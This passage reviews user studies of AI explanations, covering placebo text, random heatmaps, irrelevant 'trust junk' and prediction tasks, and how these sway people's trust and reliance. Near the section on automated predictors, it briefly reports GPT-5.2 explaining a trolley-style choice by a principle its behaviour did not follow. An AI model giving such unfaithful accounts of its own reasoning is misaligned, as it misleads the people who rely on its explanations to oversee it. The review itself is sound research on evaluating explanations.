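Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the design to software. They randomly divided 30 people into three groups of ten and asked each person to plan meals with a nutrition app on behalf of an imaginary mother. She wanted to lose four to six kilograms in three months, and salad was the food she liked least. The app was a mock-up, so everyone got the same recommendations. For lunch it recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

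One group saw no explanations. When the app asked the placebo group for personal details, it added, "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real explanation at that point described how the app would calculate calorie and nutrient needs and build a plan from them. The real explanations also included the system's certainty about each recommendation. Afterwards, participants rated statements on a five-point scale. The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed or strongly agreed with five of the statements, and how many chose the salad.

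| | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm provides truthful information | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| The algorithm helps me achieve my goals | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| I understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Having any explanation strongly affected these thirty people's ratings. Compared with no explanation, eight more people agreed with the statement about trusting the algorithm when they got a real explanation, and seven more agreed when they got the placebo. More people even felt they had understood the data processing after the placebo, which contained no information about it.

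The sample is too small to show that the placebo worked as well as the real explanation. Four out of ten people chose the salad in each group, but a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −40 to +40 percentage points, so the real explanation could have been far more or far less persuasive. Even the gap between none and four could be due to chance, since a gap at least that wide would turn up about 9% of the time if explanations had no effect on the choice. The difference on the trust statement (two people against nine) is harder to attribute to chance, though it is one of the largest among several statements. Eiband and colleagues didn't run significance tests because the groups were so small, and they cautioned that their participants, all Germans with a background in IT, might not represent other people.

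The salad result also has a problem that a larger sample would not fix. In the placebo explanation for the meals, people read that they would reach "the best result" with the recommended one, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Although the reason is empty, the promise of the best result is information that the group without explanations never saw. All four people in the placebo group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Three others said they knew the algorithm promised a better result with the salad but didn't want to override her tastes. A fair control would have included the same promise without the "since" clause.

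Ooge, Kato and Verbert's *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* used a cleaner placebo. In the study, 37 students aged 13 to 18 solved exercises on Wiski, a mathematics platform, and received recommendations for the next one. Twelve of them saw an explanation that the exercise matched their level, an estimate of how many attempts they would need and a chart of how many attempts similar students had needed. Another 12 read that the exercise "is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The other 13 saw only that it was recommended.

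The placebo did not raise trust on any of the questionnaire's measures, and in this sample the placebo group gave the platform the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. Several students noticed that the placebo explained nothing, and one complained that Wiski just says the algorithm calculated it. Another considered the same sentence enough reason to trust the algorithm. Real explanations increased a combined trust score compared with both the placebo and no explanation. But this score included students' ratings of the platform's transparency, which an explanation would be expected to improve, and answers to a single question about trust did not increase significantly.

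Students without an explanation accepted fewer recommendations than those with the placebo (*p* = 0.039 on a one-sided test). This result is weak because it comes from 25 students and is one of many tests, but the questionnaire showed no apparent effect of the placebo at all. Ooge and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which placebo explanations made people think an image-recognition system was less accurate, so an empty explanation can hurt a system's reputation as well as help it.

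### Random explanations and correct answers

Neither of these apps gave people a question with a right answer. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) describes a much larger experiment that did, with 796 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each person compared two models that predicted Airbnb prices ten times, and each time said which model would be more accurate in the real world. The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, then tested both on New York, so the New York model was better.

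The explanations were bar charts showing how much each property of the listing, such as the number of bedrooms, had contributed to the price. Some participants saw the weights of a simple linear model fitted with ridge or lasso regression. Others saw bars computed with SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The control group saw bars of random length, drawn in the same style. Half of the conditions used a "dense" dataset of 19 numerical properties, and the other half used a "sparse" one that added eight properties, most of them categorical.

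| Share of correct answers | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense data | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| Sparse data | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
| Both together | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

Random bars contain no information about either model, so people who saw them should have been right half the time. They were right 49.5% of the time on the dense data but 60.2% on the sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people with nothing else to go on picked the model with the lower displayed error on the listing in front of them, despite instructions not to rely on it. Picking the lower error gives the right answer for five of the ten dense listings and six of the ten sparse ones, so it predicts scores of 50% and 60%. The researchers present this as speculation that needs its own experiment, but the predictions are close to the observed scores,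 and choosing the smaller number is a very ordinary thing for a tired crowd worker to do.

On the sparse data, SHAP beats guessing by 19.5 points but random bars by only 9.3. Lasso, at 54.3%, does slightly better than guessing but worse than random bars, perhaps because the real bars drew people's attention away from the displayed error, which happened to be a useful clue. Rater generosity doesn't explain these results, because people couldn't raise their scores by being agreeable. A random explanation is still useful here because people may get the answer from something else on the screen, and comparing the results only with chance would mean crediting the explanation for their success.

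Each version had only ten listings, and in the researchers' statistical model the listing mattered more than almost any other factor. SHAP's advantage on this sparse dataset might therefore not hold for ten different listings.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a randomised trial that compared the model's heatmaps with heatmaps that did not depend on the picture, whereas Kim and colleagues had compared their bird heatmaps with chance. They recruited 1,058 people to guess the age of a person in a photograph, with or without seeing a model's guess, and paid the best performers double. There were three kinds of heatmap. The faithful ones came from the model that made the guess and highlighted areas such as the eyes and the lines on the face. The faulty ones came from a second model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness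 revealed the age, and these often highlighted the wall behind the person. The random ones were blobs near the edge of the picture. All the guesses shown came from the same good model, so only the explanation varied.

People guessing alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average. With the model's guess, their error fell to 8.4 years. Adding heatmaps changed little. The error was 8.0 years with faithful heatmaps, 8.5 with faulty ones and 8.7 with random ones. It rose as the heatmaps got worse, as one would hope, but none of the differences between heatmaps was statistically significant. The study had enough guesses for a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, so a large benefit is unlikely. The researchers measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's, and it didn't differ significantly either. Faithful heatmaps might still have moved guesses up to about a year closer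 to the model's, and random ones up to a year and a half further away.

When asked afterwards how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, people gave the faithful heatmaps 5.37 out of 7, the faulty ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. The score for random heatmaps is the closest thing in these studies to a false-acceptance rate. It was above the middle of the scale and only 0.66 points below the score for faithful ones. Had the study included only faithful heatmaps, 5.37 would have looked like solid approval. However, the question combined understandability with reasonableness, so someone could have given a random heatmap a 5 because it was easy to understand, without finding it reasonable.

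Some participants noticed that the heatmaps were wrong but didn't care. One wrote that the model did a poor job of recognising faces "but the ages sound mostly correct", so they accepted its estimates. This participant sensibly judged the model by its answers. People can therefore keep trusting a model even when its bad explanation hasn't persuaded them.

### Evidence that people resist

In the study by Chu and colleagues, random explanations did not make people follow the model more. Two other experiments are stronger evidence against the idea that any explanation will increase trust.

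Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to find offensive tweets and analysed 286 valid responses. Each person first labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets again with help from one of three classifiers, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The 3% classifier was trained on reversed labels. Some people saw four highlighted words per tweet that had driven the classifier's decision, some saw randomly highlighted words, and some saw no highlighting.

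Highlighting never increased reported trust, which the researchers measured with a 19-item questionnaire on a five-point scale. For the best classifier, average trust was 3.0 without highlights and 2.7 with either faithful or random ones. For the middle classifier, it was 2.6 both without highlights and with faithful ones, but 2.2 with random ones, so people noticed that the random highlights made no sense and trusted the system less because of them. The worst classifier scored between 1.9 and 2.0 in all three conditions. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that a good explanation can't mislead people into trusting a bad classifier. That conclusion is fair for this classifier, but its errors were unusually easy to notice, because participants had just labelled the same tweets themselves and its labels differed from theirs on nearly all of them.

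People's behaviour was less reassuring. The researchers counted how often someone who had labelled a tweet correctly switched to the classifier's wrong label. With the most accurate classifier, this happened in 6% of the possible cases without highlights, 17% with random highlights and 36% with faithful ones. The group without highlights, which reported the most trust, was the hardest to mislead. But a classifier that is right 97% of the time makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each of these percentages comes from roughly one opportunity per person in a group of about 30. The researchers also say that the measure needs validating. For the middling classifier, the rates were between 11% and 13% in all three groups. These figures raise more concern about faithful highlights than random ones, because showing people the words that misled a good classifier may mislead them too.

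The second experiment presented explanations as fluent text instead of highlights. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them an AI system's predictions and let them change their answers. The system was fake and set up to be right half the time. Half of the participants also saw "bogus explanations" of the predictions. To produce each one, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had most influenced the prediction, and had it write the justification.

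Among the 40 people who saw these texts, 7 switched to the system's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only the predictions. A difference of three people is too small to show that bogus explanations reduce reliance, though the result is sometimes read that way. On average, both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. The groups also differed before they saw any predictions, with the one that would get explanations taking longer and getting 70% of the songs right, against 63% in the other. The experiment does show that people who had already made up their minds rarely switched, with or without an explanation, and they were right not to because they were more accurate than the system.

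Yet the people who saw explanations reported slightly more trust. On a scale from −2 to 2, their median was −0.22, compared with −0.55 in the other group, although only 31 people filled in this questionnaire. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody remarked on the praise for a singer's delivery or an upbeat tempo in some explanations, even though the system supposedly had access only to the artist, the country and the lyrics.

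### True statements that explain nothing

Two further experiments found increases in both trust and agreement. Their explanations consisted of accurate information that had little or nothing to do with how the model worked.

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, told 162 people that a system called SAL3 would help them label data. The tasks were to judge whether someone had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day somewhere in Australia, or whether a water source was safe to drink. Each person did four tasks from each of two types. SAL3 actually chose its answers at random, and the researchers selected cases in which it was right half the time and no extreme values made the answer obvious. People answered first, saw SAL3's prediction, and could then change their answer. The treatment group also saw a justification, for example that 86%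 of people with similar values for the listed features were at low risk of a stroke.

When SAL3 disagreed with someone's first answer, giving a justification multiplied the odds of switching by about 2.2 (95% interval 1.04 to 4.56). People in the treatment group were also more confident in their final answers, and their odds of agreeing that they trusted the system were about 2.7 times as high. People who had no confidence in their first answer switched in about 71% of cases without a justification and 87% with one.

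These justifications were misleading about SAL3, which had not used any features, but they were not empty. If 86% of similar people really are at low risk, that is some evidence that this person is too, and a careful reader who knew nothing about strokes might reasonably change an answer because of it. But the software selected the evidence deceptively. It searched for similar cases that supported SAL3's prediction, and when fewer than 60% did, it gave another kind of justification instead, which listed values that would have changed the prediction. Part of the extra switching may therefore have come from people using real but one-sided evidence, and the study can't separate this from the effect of having any explanation at all. A justification about a different patient would have helped separate the two.

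Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a model that would be indefensible to anyone who knew its rule. It predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. Because most people in the data passed, the model is right 93.7% of the time. That sounds impressive, but it is lower than the 94.8% accuracy of predicting that everyone passes.

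The 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. The basic version showed a candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note about where the model came from. A second version added accuracy statistics. The fullest version also had charts comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results. None of these additions revealed that the model used only race and gender. "Trust junk" is a term for such additions, which increase trust without helping anyone judge the model.

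People who saw the fullest version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and a larger share of their errors came from following the model (89% against 75%). Their trust scores were also higher than the basic group's (25.3 against 16.8). The basic group rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, while both other groups rated it at 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. In the basic group, 12 of 28 people mentioned possible problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

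These effects are large, but each group had only 27 or 28 people, and a replication with more participants might well find smaller effects. As with SAL3, some of the extra material was irrelevant to the model but relevant to the task. The exam results of similar candidates help predict whether this one will pass, and someone who used them would often have agreed with a model that passes nearly everyone. That can explain part of the rise in agreement, but it doesn't justify the higher ratings for racial fairness, which nothing on the screen supported.

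### Why the results disagree

The table compares results for people who saw the empty, random or irrelevant material with those for people who saw no explanation (or, for the bar exam, less of it). The Airbnb experiment had no such comparison group.

| Study | What people saw | Reported trust | Following the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues, 30 people | "The algorithm needs this", plus a promise | Higher | Higher (4 of 10 against 0) |
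| Ooge and colleagues, 37 people | "The algorithm calculated this" | No clear difference | Higher |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, 286 people | Random highlighted words | Lower or unchanged | Unclear |
| Chu and colleagues, 1,058 people | Heatmaps of the background | Not compared | No clear difference |
| Spillner and colleagues, 80 people | Fluent text about a random lyric | Slightly higher, 31 people | No clear difference |
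| Sadeghi and colleagues, 162 people | Selected facts about similar cases | Higher | Higher |
| Correll and colleagues, 83 people | Accuracy, charts and similar cases | Higher | Higher |

Differences in stakes don't explain these results well, although the photocopier experiment seemed to show that people pay attention when agreeing would inconvenience them. Irrelevant explanations swayed people on strokes and drinking water, but not on Eurovision, a much less serious subject. Nobody in the stroke study would have harmed a patient by getting it wrong, though, so rewards for accuracy are a better measure of what participants had at stake. The two studies that offered money or a place on a leaderboard, those with the photographs and the songs, found no clear effect on behaviour. That fits the idea that higher stakes make people pay attention, but it is weak evidence because the two studies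 differ from the rest in many other ways. None of the experiments with AI varied the stakes while holding everything else fixed.

The disagreement between earlier studies is better explained by how easily people can check the answer, as Sadeghi and colleagues had proposed. If people can see whether an answer is right, they have little need of an explanation, and if they can't, they look for other signs that the system is competent. Anyone can judge whether a tweet is offensive, and most people have some idea of a stranger's age or of what makes a terrible Eurovision entry, but hardly anyone can tell from a list of measurements whether water is safe to drink. However, the researchers' own experiment did not support the idea. If difficulty makes people susceptible, explanations should have had the largest effect on people who were unsure of their first answer. Those people followed SAL3 much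 more often with or without explanations, and the effect of the explanations did not vary significantly with confidence. The test may have been too weak to detect a moderate difference.

Results can differ between behaviour and questionnaires, but in no consistent direction. With the mathematics exercises, the placebo changed what students did but not what they reported. With Eurovision it was, if anything, the reverse. With the most accurate tweet classifier, people who saw highlights reported less trust and were easier to mislead. So one can't assume that questionnaires exaggerate the effect of an empty explanation and that behaviour shows its true size. A study that measures only one of the two may miss the effect.

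The studies also differ in how good the worthless explanation looks, which seems at least as important as ease of checking. Randomly highlighted words and blobs on a wall are visibly wrong, and some people noticed them and marked them down. The facts about similar patients and bar candidates were true, specific and on topic, much like the near-miss descriptions of neurons that raters find hardest to reject. The Eurovision texts don't fit this pattern neatly. They were fluent and still changed few answers, but people in that study had their own opinions and a system that performed worse than they did. The visibly random explanations mostly came with tasks that people could check, and the convincing ones with tasks that they couldn't. To find out which difference matters, a study would have to vary the two independently, for instance by giving random highlights and polished irrelevant text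 to people judging both tweets and water samples.

If appearance matters, a random heatmap is an easy control to beat in ratings of explanations, just as a random label is for a neuron. The three experiments with the most convincing material, on songs, SAL3 and the bar exam, did not include a faithful explanation in the same style. They can show that polished but irrelevant explanations change people's trust, but not how much more faithful ones would have changed it. A simple way to find out would be to give half of the participants real explanations of a working model and the other half the same explanations swapped between cases.

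## Experiments that make people choose or predict instead of rate

A rating scale doesn't discourage generosity, because someone who likes every explanation can give them all high marks. If they instead have to pick which of four explanations belongs to the correct answer, and they like all four equally, they can only guess.

Asking people to choose also reveals whether they can tell good explanations from bad ones when they are reluctant to reject either. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, people who see one correct and one incorrect explanation side by side pick the correct one with probability Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ converts standard deviations on a normal curve into a proportion. The imaginary raters who approved 90% of correct descriptions and 70% of near misses had a *d′* of 0.76. Given one of each, they would choose the correct description about 70% of the time.

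Some biases remain when people choose or predict instead of rating. People may favour the first or last option, as some did with item-specific survey questions. If researchers shuffle the options, this habit only lowers the score, because someone who always picks the first of four is right 25% of the time. Prior knowledge and stray cues are a bigger problem because they can raise the score. A birdwatcher can pick the right species without looking at the explanation, and people who saw random bars in the Airbnb experiment apparently got 60% right by choosing the smaller displayed error.

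### Agreement and distinction tasks

Kim and colleagues compared the two formats directly. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, and each study tested one of four explanation methods on one task. GradCAM draws a heatmap for an existing classifier. BagNet is itself a classifier. It scores small patches of the picture for each class and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the evidence behind its answer. ProtoPNet compares parts of the picture with patches from training photographs and predicts the class with the best matches. ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. The researchers shortened the tree so that participants made only the last two decisions and arrived at one of four classes.

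The table gives the results for photographs of birds and of everyday objects. People accepted or rejected a single prediction in the agreement task, and tried to pick the correct prediction out of four in the distinction task.

| Method and pictures | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted incorrect predictions | Found the right answer of four, classifier right | Found the right answer of four, classifier wrong |
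|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| GradCAM, objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

On average, people found about 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. People chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With every method, they accepted most of the wrong predictions, though they accepted correct ones at least slightly more often.

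The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes because anyone who sees a photograph of a school bus can choose "school bus" over "ambulance" without looking at the four heatmaps. In the agreement task, however, this meant that people had to say how confident they were in a prediction without knowing what it was, and a heatmap alone gave them little reason to object. Users of a real system would see the name, and some would immediately reject a wrong one such as "albatross". The 60% is therefore a poor guide to how often people accept wrong predictions in other settings.

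With GradCAM's explanations for birds, people accepted the classifier's right and wrong predictions almost equally often in the agreement task, yet they did better in the distinction task than with any other method, at 71.2%. How well they could identify the classifier's prediction helps explain the difference. When asked which of the four classes the classifier had predicted, people using GradCAM answered correctly 69.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. They could often identify the prediction, which leads to the right answer when the classifier is right but doesn't help anyone catch a mistake. When the classifier was wrong, people found the correct bird only 26.4% of the time.

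With BagNet, people could find the classifier's prediction just by picking the reddest of four heatmaps, but for birds they found it only 50.4% of the time when the classifier was right. The heatmaps for different classes evidently looked much alike. In another version of the object studies, the researchers told people what was really in the picture. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 4 points in six of eight comparisons. This may have been because people started to favour heatmaps that covered the object, but with 50 people per study, such small drops could be chance.

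People valued the explanations anyway. On average, they said they would prefer a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. After the task, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8, between "fair" and "good", and lowered it to 3.5 when they learned their scores. Several said they had expected to do better.

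### Predicting a model that behaves as people expect

Asking people to predict a model's output also removes the reward for agreeing, but a high score may have nothing to do with the explanation. If a model usually gives the right answer, people can predict it by working out the right answer themselves. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, connect this with belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by whether it fits one's existing beliefs rather than by its logic. In a standard example, people hear that all birds are animals and no animals can fly, and must say whether it follows that no birds can fly. It does, but people reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats.

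To separate the two routes to a good score, González and colleagues used two models that answer questions by selecting words from a passage. One was good at the task. They had trained the other to find the last word of the question and select its first occurrence in the passage, a simple rule that nobody would expect. The researchers asked 123 people to predict which words a model would select, and showed them its actual answer after each attempt. Some people also saw highlights on the ten words that one of two methods ranked as most important. The gradients method measures how sensitive the output is to each word. Integrated gradients adds up this sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real text.

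| Share of predictions that matched the model | No explanation | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Model with the odd rule | 16% | 69% | 58% |

A researcher who tested only the good model would conclude that integrated gradients is the better method, but the order reverses with the odd model. People who saw no highlights never learned the odd rule, and they gave the true answer three times as often as the model's answer (48% against 16%).

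The first column also affects how to read the other two. People shown integrated gradients made far more correct predictions for the good model than for the odd one, but the improvement over no explanation was about the same, at 39 and 42 points. A reader who saw only the raw scores would have credited the highlights with correct predictions that came from what people already believed. Prediction tests therefore need a group, or an earlier round, in which people predict the model's output without seeing the explanation.

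However, González and colleagues left the highlights on the test passages. The highlighted words were those that most affected where the model's answer began and ended, so people could sometimes copy the answer from them. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had ruled this out by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. González and colleagues object that nobody can learn a complicated model from a handful of examples, so people will fall back on their beliefs. Both sides have a point, because the two designs measure different things. If people can see the highlights during the test, a good score may only mean that the highlights point to the answer. A good score without them means that people learned something they could apply to a new case, which is closer to what "understanding the model" usually means but much harder to achieve.

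The stricter design produced little evidence that explanations help. Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output on new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted again. The researchers used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so knowing the true answer didn't help, and they didn't let students skip difficult cases. In a second test, students saw an explained case and predicted what the model would do with an altered version of it.

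In 20 comparisons covering five explanation methods, only two gains were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one on average. LIME, which approximates a complex model near one input with a simple weighted sum, improved students' predictions from tables of personal data by 11 points. A method based on comparison with typical examples improved predictions about altered cases by 9.5 points. Students also rated how well the explanations revealed the model's reasons, but the ratings did not predict which explanations helped with altered cases. A combination of several methods was among the best rated but did not clearly improve predictions on either kind of data.

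Results also depend on the task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmaps with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios and found that the same method could help much more in one scenario than in another.

Belief bias can also distort a choice between two models. In a second experiment by González and colleagues, 48 people saw highlights from two models and chose the one that would perform better in the real world. When the alternative was the model with the odd rule, they picked the good model 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. The researchers then replaced the odd model with a mediocre one that worked in a more ordinary way. Accuracy was still 85% with gradients, but it fell to 52% with integrated gradients, close to chance. In half of the comments on integrated gradients in this condition, participants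 complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

Their main remedy is to test explanations on models that people can't predict from their own beliefs, and on pairs of models that are closer in quality. Another is to add distracting sentences to the passages, which cause the model to make mistakes but don't mislead the reader. When they did this with the good model and showed gradients, people's predictions matched the true answer 60% of the time and the model's answer only 49%, which suggests that people were still answering the question themselves. The researchers also recommend removing ambiguous questions, paying crowd workers more for accuracy than for speed, and using invented settings, such as recommending medicines to aliens, where nobody has prior beliefs. But a doctor who checks a medical model will use what she knows about medicine, and a study with aliens can't show whether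 an explanation adds anything to that knowledge.

### Confident predictions and automated predictors

People can also feel that an explanation has helped them predict a model when it has barely done so. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw the answer that GPT-4, a 2023 model, gave to a yes-or-no question, then predicted its answer to a related one. When they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth call this gain modest, but it is so small that it could be due to chance. They also describe people who abandoned a correct first guess because of a plausible detail in the explanation that did not determine the model's answer.

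Explanations have looked more useful when language models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer about a second patient who differed in at most two details, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

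gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. Across the 18 models, gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that gave the same answer, so the benefit probably didn't come only from general knowledge about heart disease. This is some of the best evidence that models' explanations of themselves contain real information. But for 5% to 15% of explanations, all five predictors were wrong when they had the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

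Automated predictors can take the same shortcut as people. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers on equal numbers of cases that the classifier got right and wrong. A predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% with only a task description and the class names, without examples or explanations. To reach 70%, they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's wrong answers. Real explanations raised the scores only slightly.

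Hiding the class names, as Kim and colleagues had done, should block this shortcut, but it created another in an experiment by Poché and colleagues. They replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". A deliberately useless explanation, which revealed only that Class_0 meant surgeon, beat every real method. The bird heatmaps contained no words, so they could hardly have revealed a name this way. But when explanations are written in words, hiding the class names can make the test measure how well each explanation reveals them.

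### When people make their own decisions

People who can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation may still not use the explanation when making a decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with photographs of meals. A simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Participants saw two kinds of explanation, one showing four plates that the system classed as similar and the other listing the ingredients it had recognised.

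In one online experiment, 183 people predicted what the system would decide. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them were given the system's recommendations and explanations. Those 65 people and everyone in the first experiment each saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the system* | | |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
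| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| *Making their own decision* | | |
| Preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred similar plates and reported trusting them more in the prediction task, but favored the ingredient list on both measures when they had to make a decision. They were also more likely to follow the system's mistakes with the ingredient list. The prediction task did not reveal this difference. When the system's explanations contained errors, people predicted its decisions about equally well with similar plates (40%) and ingredient lists (41%). Repeating both experiments produced the same main results.

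Overall accuracy did not differ between the two kinds of explanation in either task, so the prediction task only failed to reveal a difference in how people handle errors. That difference matters most if the purpose of an explanation is oversight. People made 46% of decisions correctly on their own, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with both recommendations and explanations, but they would have scored 75% by following every recommendation.

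Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the system's output forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skim or skip it. In an in-person study that supports this, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. The sample is small, so the result is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that people in think-aloud studies use explanations as they normally would.

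In Pafla, Larson and Hancock's *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), people performed best with the explanations that were rated lowest. Each of 136 participants judged whether eight answers to questions about short passages were correct. Some participants saw highlighted words, some saw a written explanation, and some saw neither. Highlights from integrated gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust. Yet people who saw them judged 97 of 120 answers correctly, compared with 95 of 120 for people with the same questions and no explanation, and 92 of 128 for people who saw highlights made by other people. Participants who reported more trust in the AI tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.38).

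The differences between conditions were not statistically significant, and each condition had only about 15 people, so the study can't establish that bad explanations improve performance. Pafla and colleagues speculate that people checked the answers more carefully when the highlights looked unhelpful. People took longer with integrated gradients than with human highlights, which is consistent with that explanation, but the integrated gradients highlights could also have slowed them down by being confusing.

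The correlation with trust has a simpler explanation. The researchers chose four correct and four incorrect answers for each person without telling them, and an AI system that is wrong half the time deserves little trust. Participants accepted 95% of the correct answers and 48% of the incorrect ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.7 and a *c* of about −0.8, a strong bias towards accepting answers. Because half the answers were incorrect, this bias led to many mistakes.

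Suppose a trusting person accepts 98% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, while a sceptic accepts 90% and 30%. If half of the answers are correct, the sceptic judges 80% of them correctly and the trusting person 69%. If the AI system improves and 90% are correct, the trusting person scores higher, with 92% against the sceptic's 88%. It is also unclear whether trust affected how well people judged the answers or the reverse, since people reported their trust after seeing all eight answers, and those who had noticed more errors had good reason to trust the system less.

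Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found that a difference between methods may not show up in ratings. They asked 166 graduates in information technology to estimate how accurate an image classifier was on various classes of images. Estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with heatmaps from GradCAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation (a method that mostly highlights edges) and 21.3 with LIME. Ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three. GradCAM's advantage is small. The study also had no group that saw no heatmaps, so it can't show that any of the three methods helped.

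### Superficial cues and correct rankings

A correct choice shows that people found some difference between the options, but it may be a superficial one. In the bird studies, people could identify BagNet's prediction from the amount of red without learning anything about why the classifier preferred that bird. Similarly, if the correct description of a neuron is usually the longest of four, raters can pick it by length. Researchers can prevent this by using swapped descriptions as the wrong options, or near misses for a harder test.

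Ratings, meanwhile, can be far too generous and still put methods in the right order. In the age-guessing experiment, people rated even random heatmaps generously but still gave faithful ones the highest marks. The formula for the approval rate shows when to expect this. If raters have the same TA and FA for two methods, then

*p*₁ − *p*₂ = (*t*₁ − *t*₂) × (TA − FA)

so the method with more correct explanations gets more approval as long as TA is larger than FA. With TA = 0.90 and FA = 0.70, a method that is correct 60% of the time gets 82% approval, and one that is correct 30% of the time gets 76%. Both figures are much too high and the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 6, but the order is right, and a large enough study would detect it.

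A worse method can get higher ratings than a better one if its mistakes are more convincing. Suppose the better method fails in obvious ways, so raters approve only 10% of its incorrect descriptions, while the worse method produces near misses. The better method then gets 58% approval and the worse one still gets 76%. Methods that use a more fluent language model to write descriptions may well gain approval this way, so comparing methods by their ratings requires a separate false-acceptance rate for each.

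## Ratings of neuron and feature descriptions against random and swapped labels

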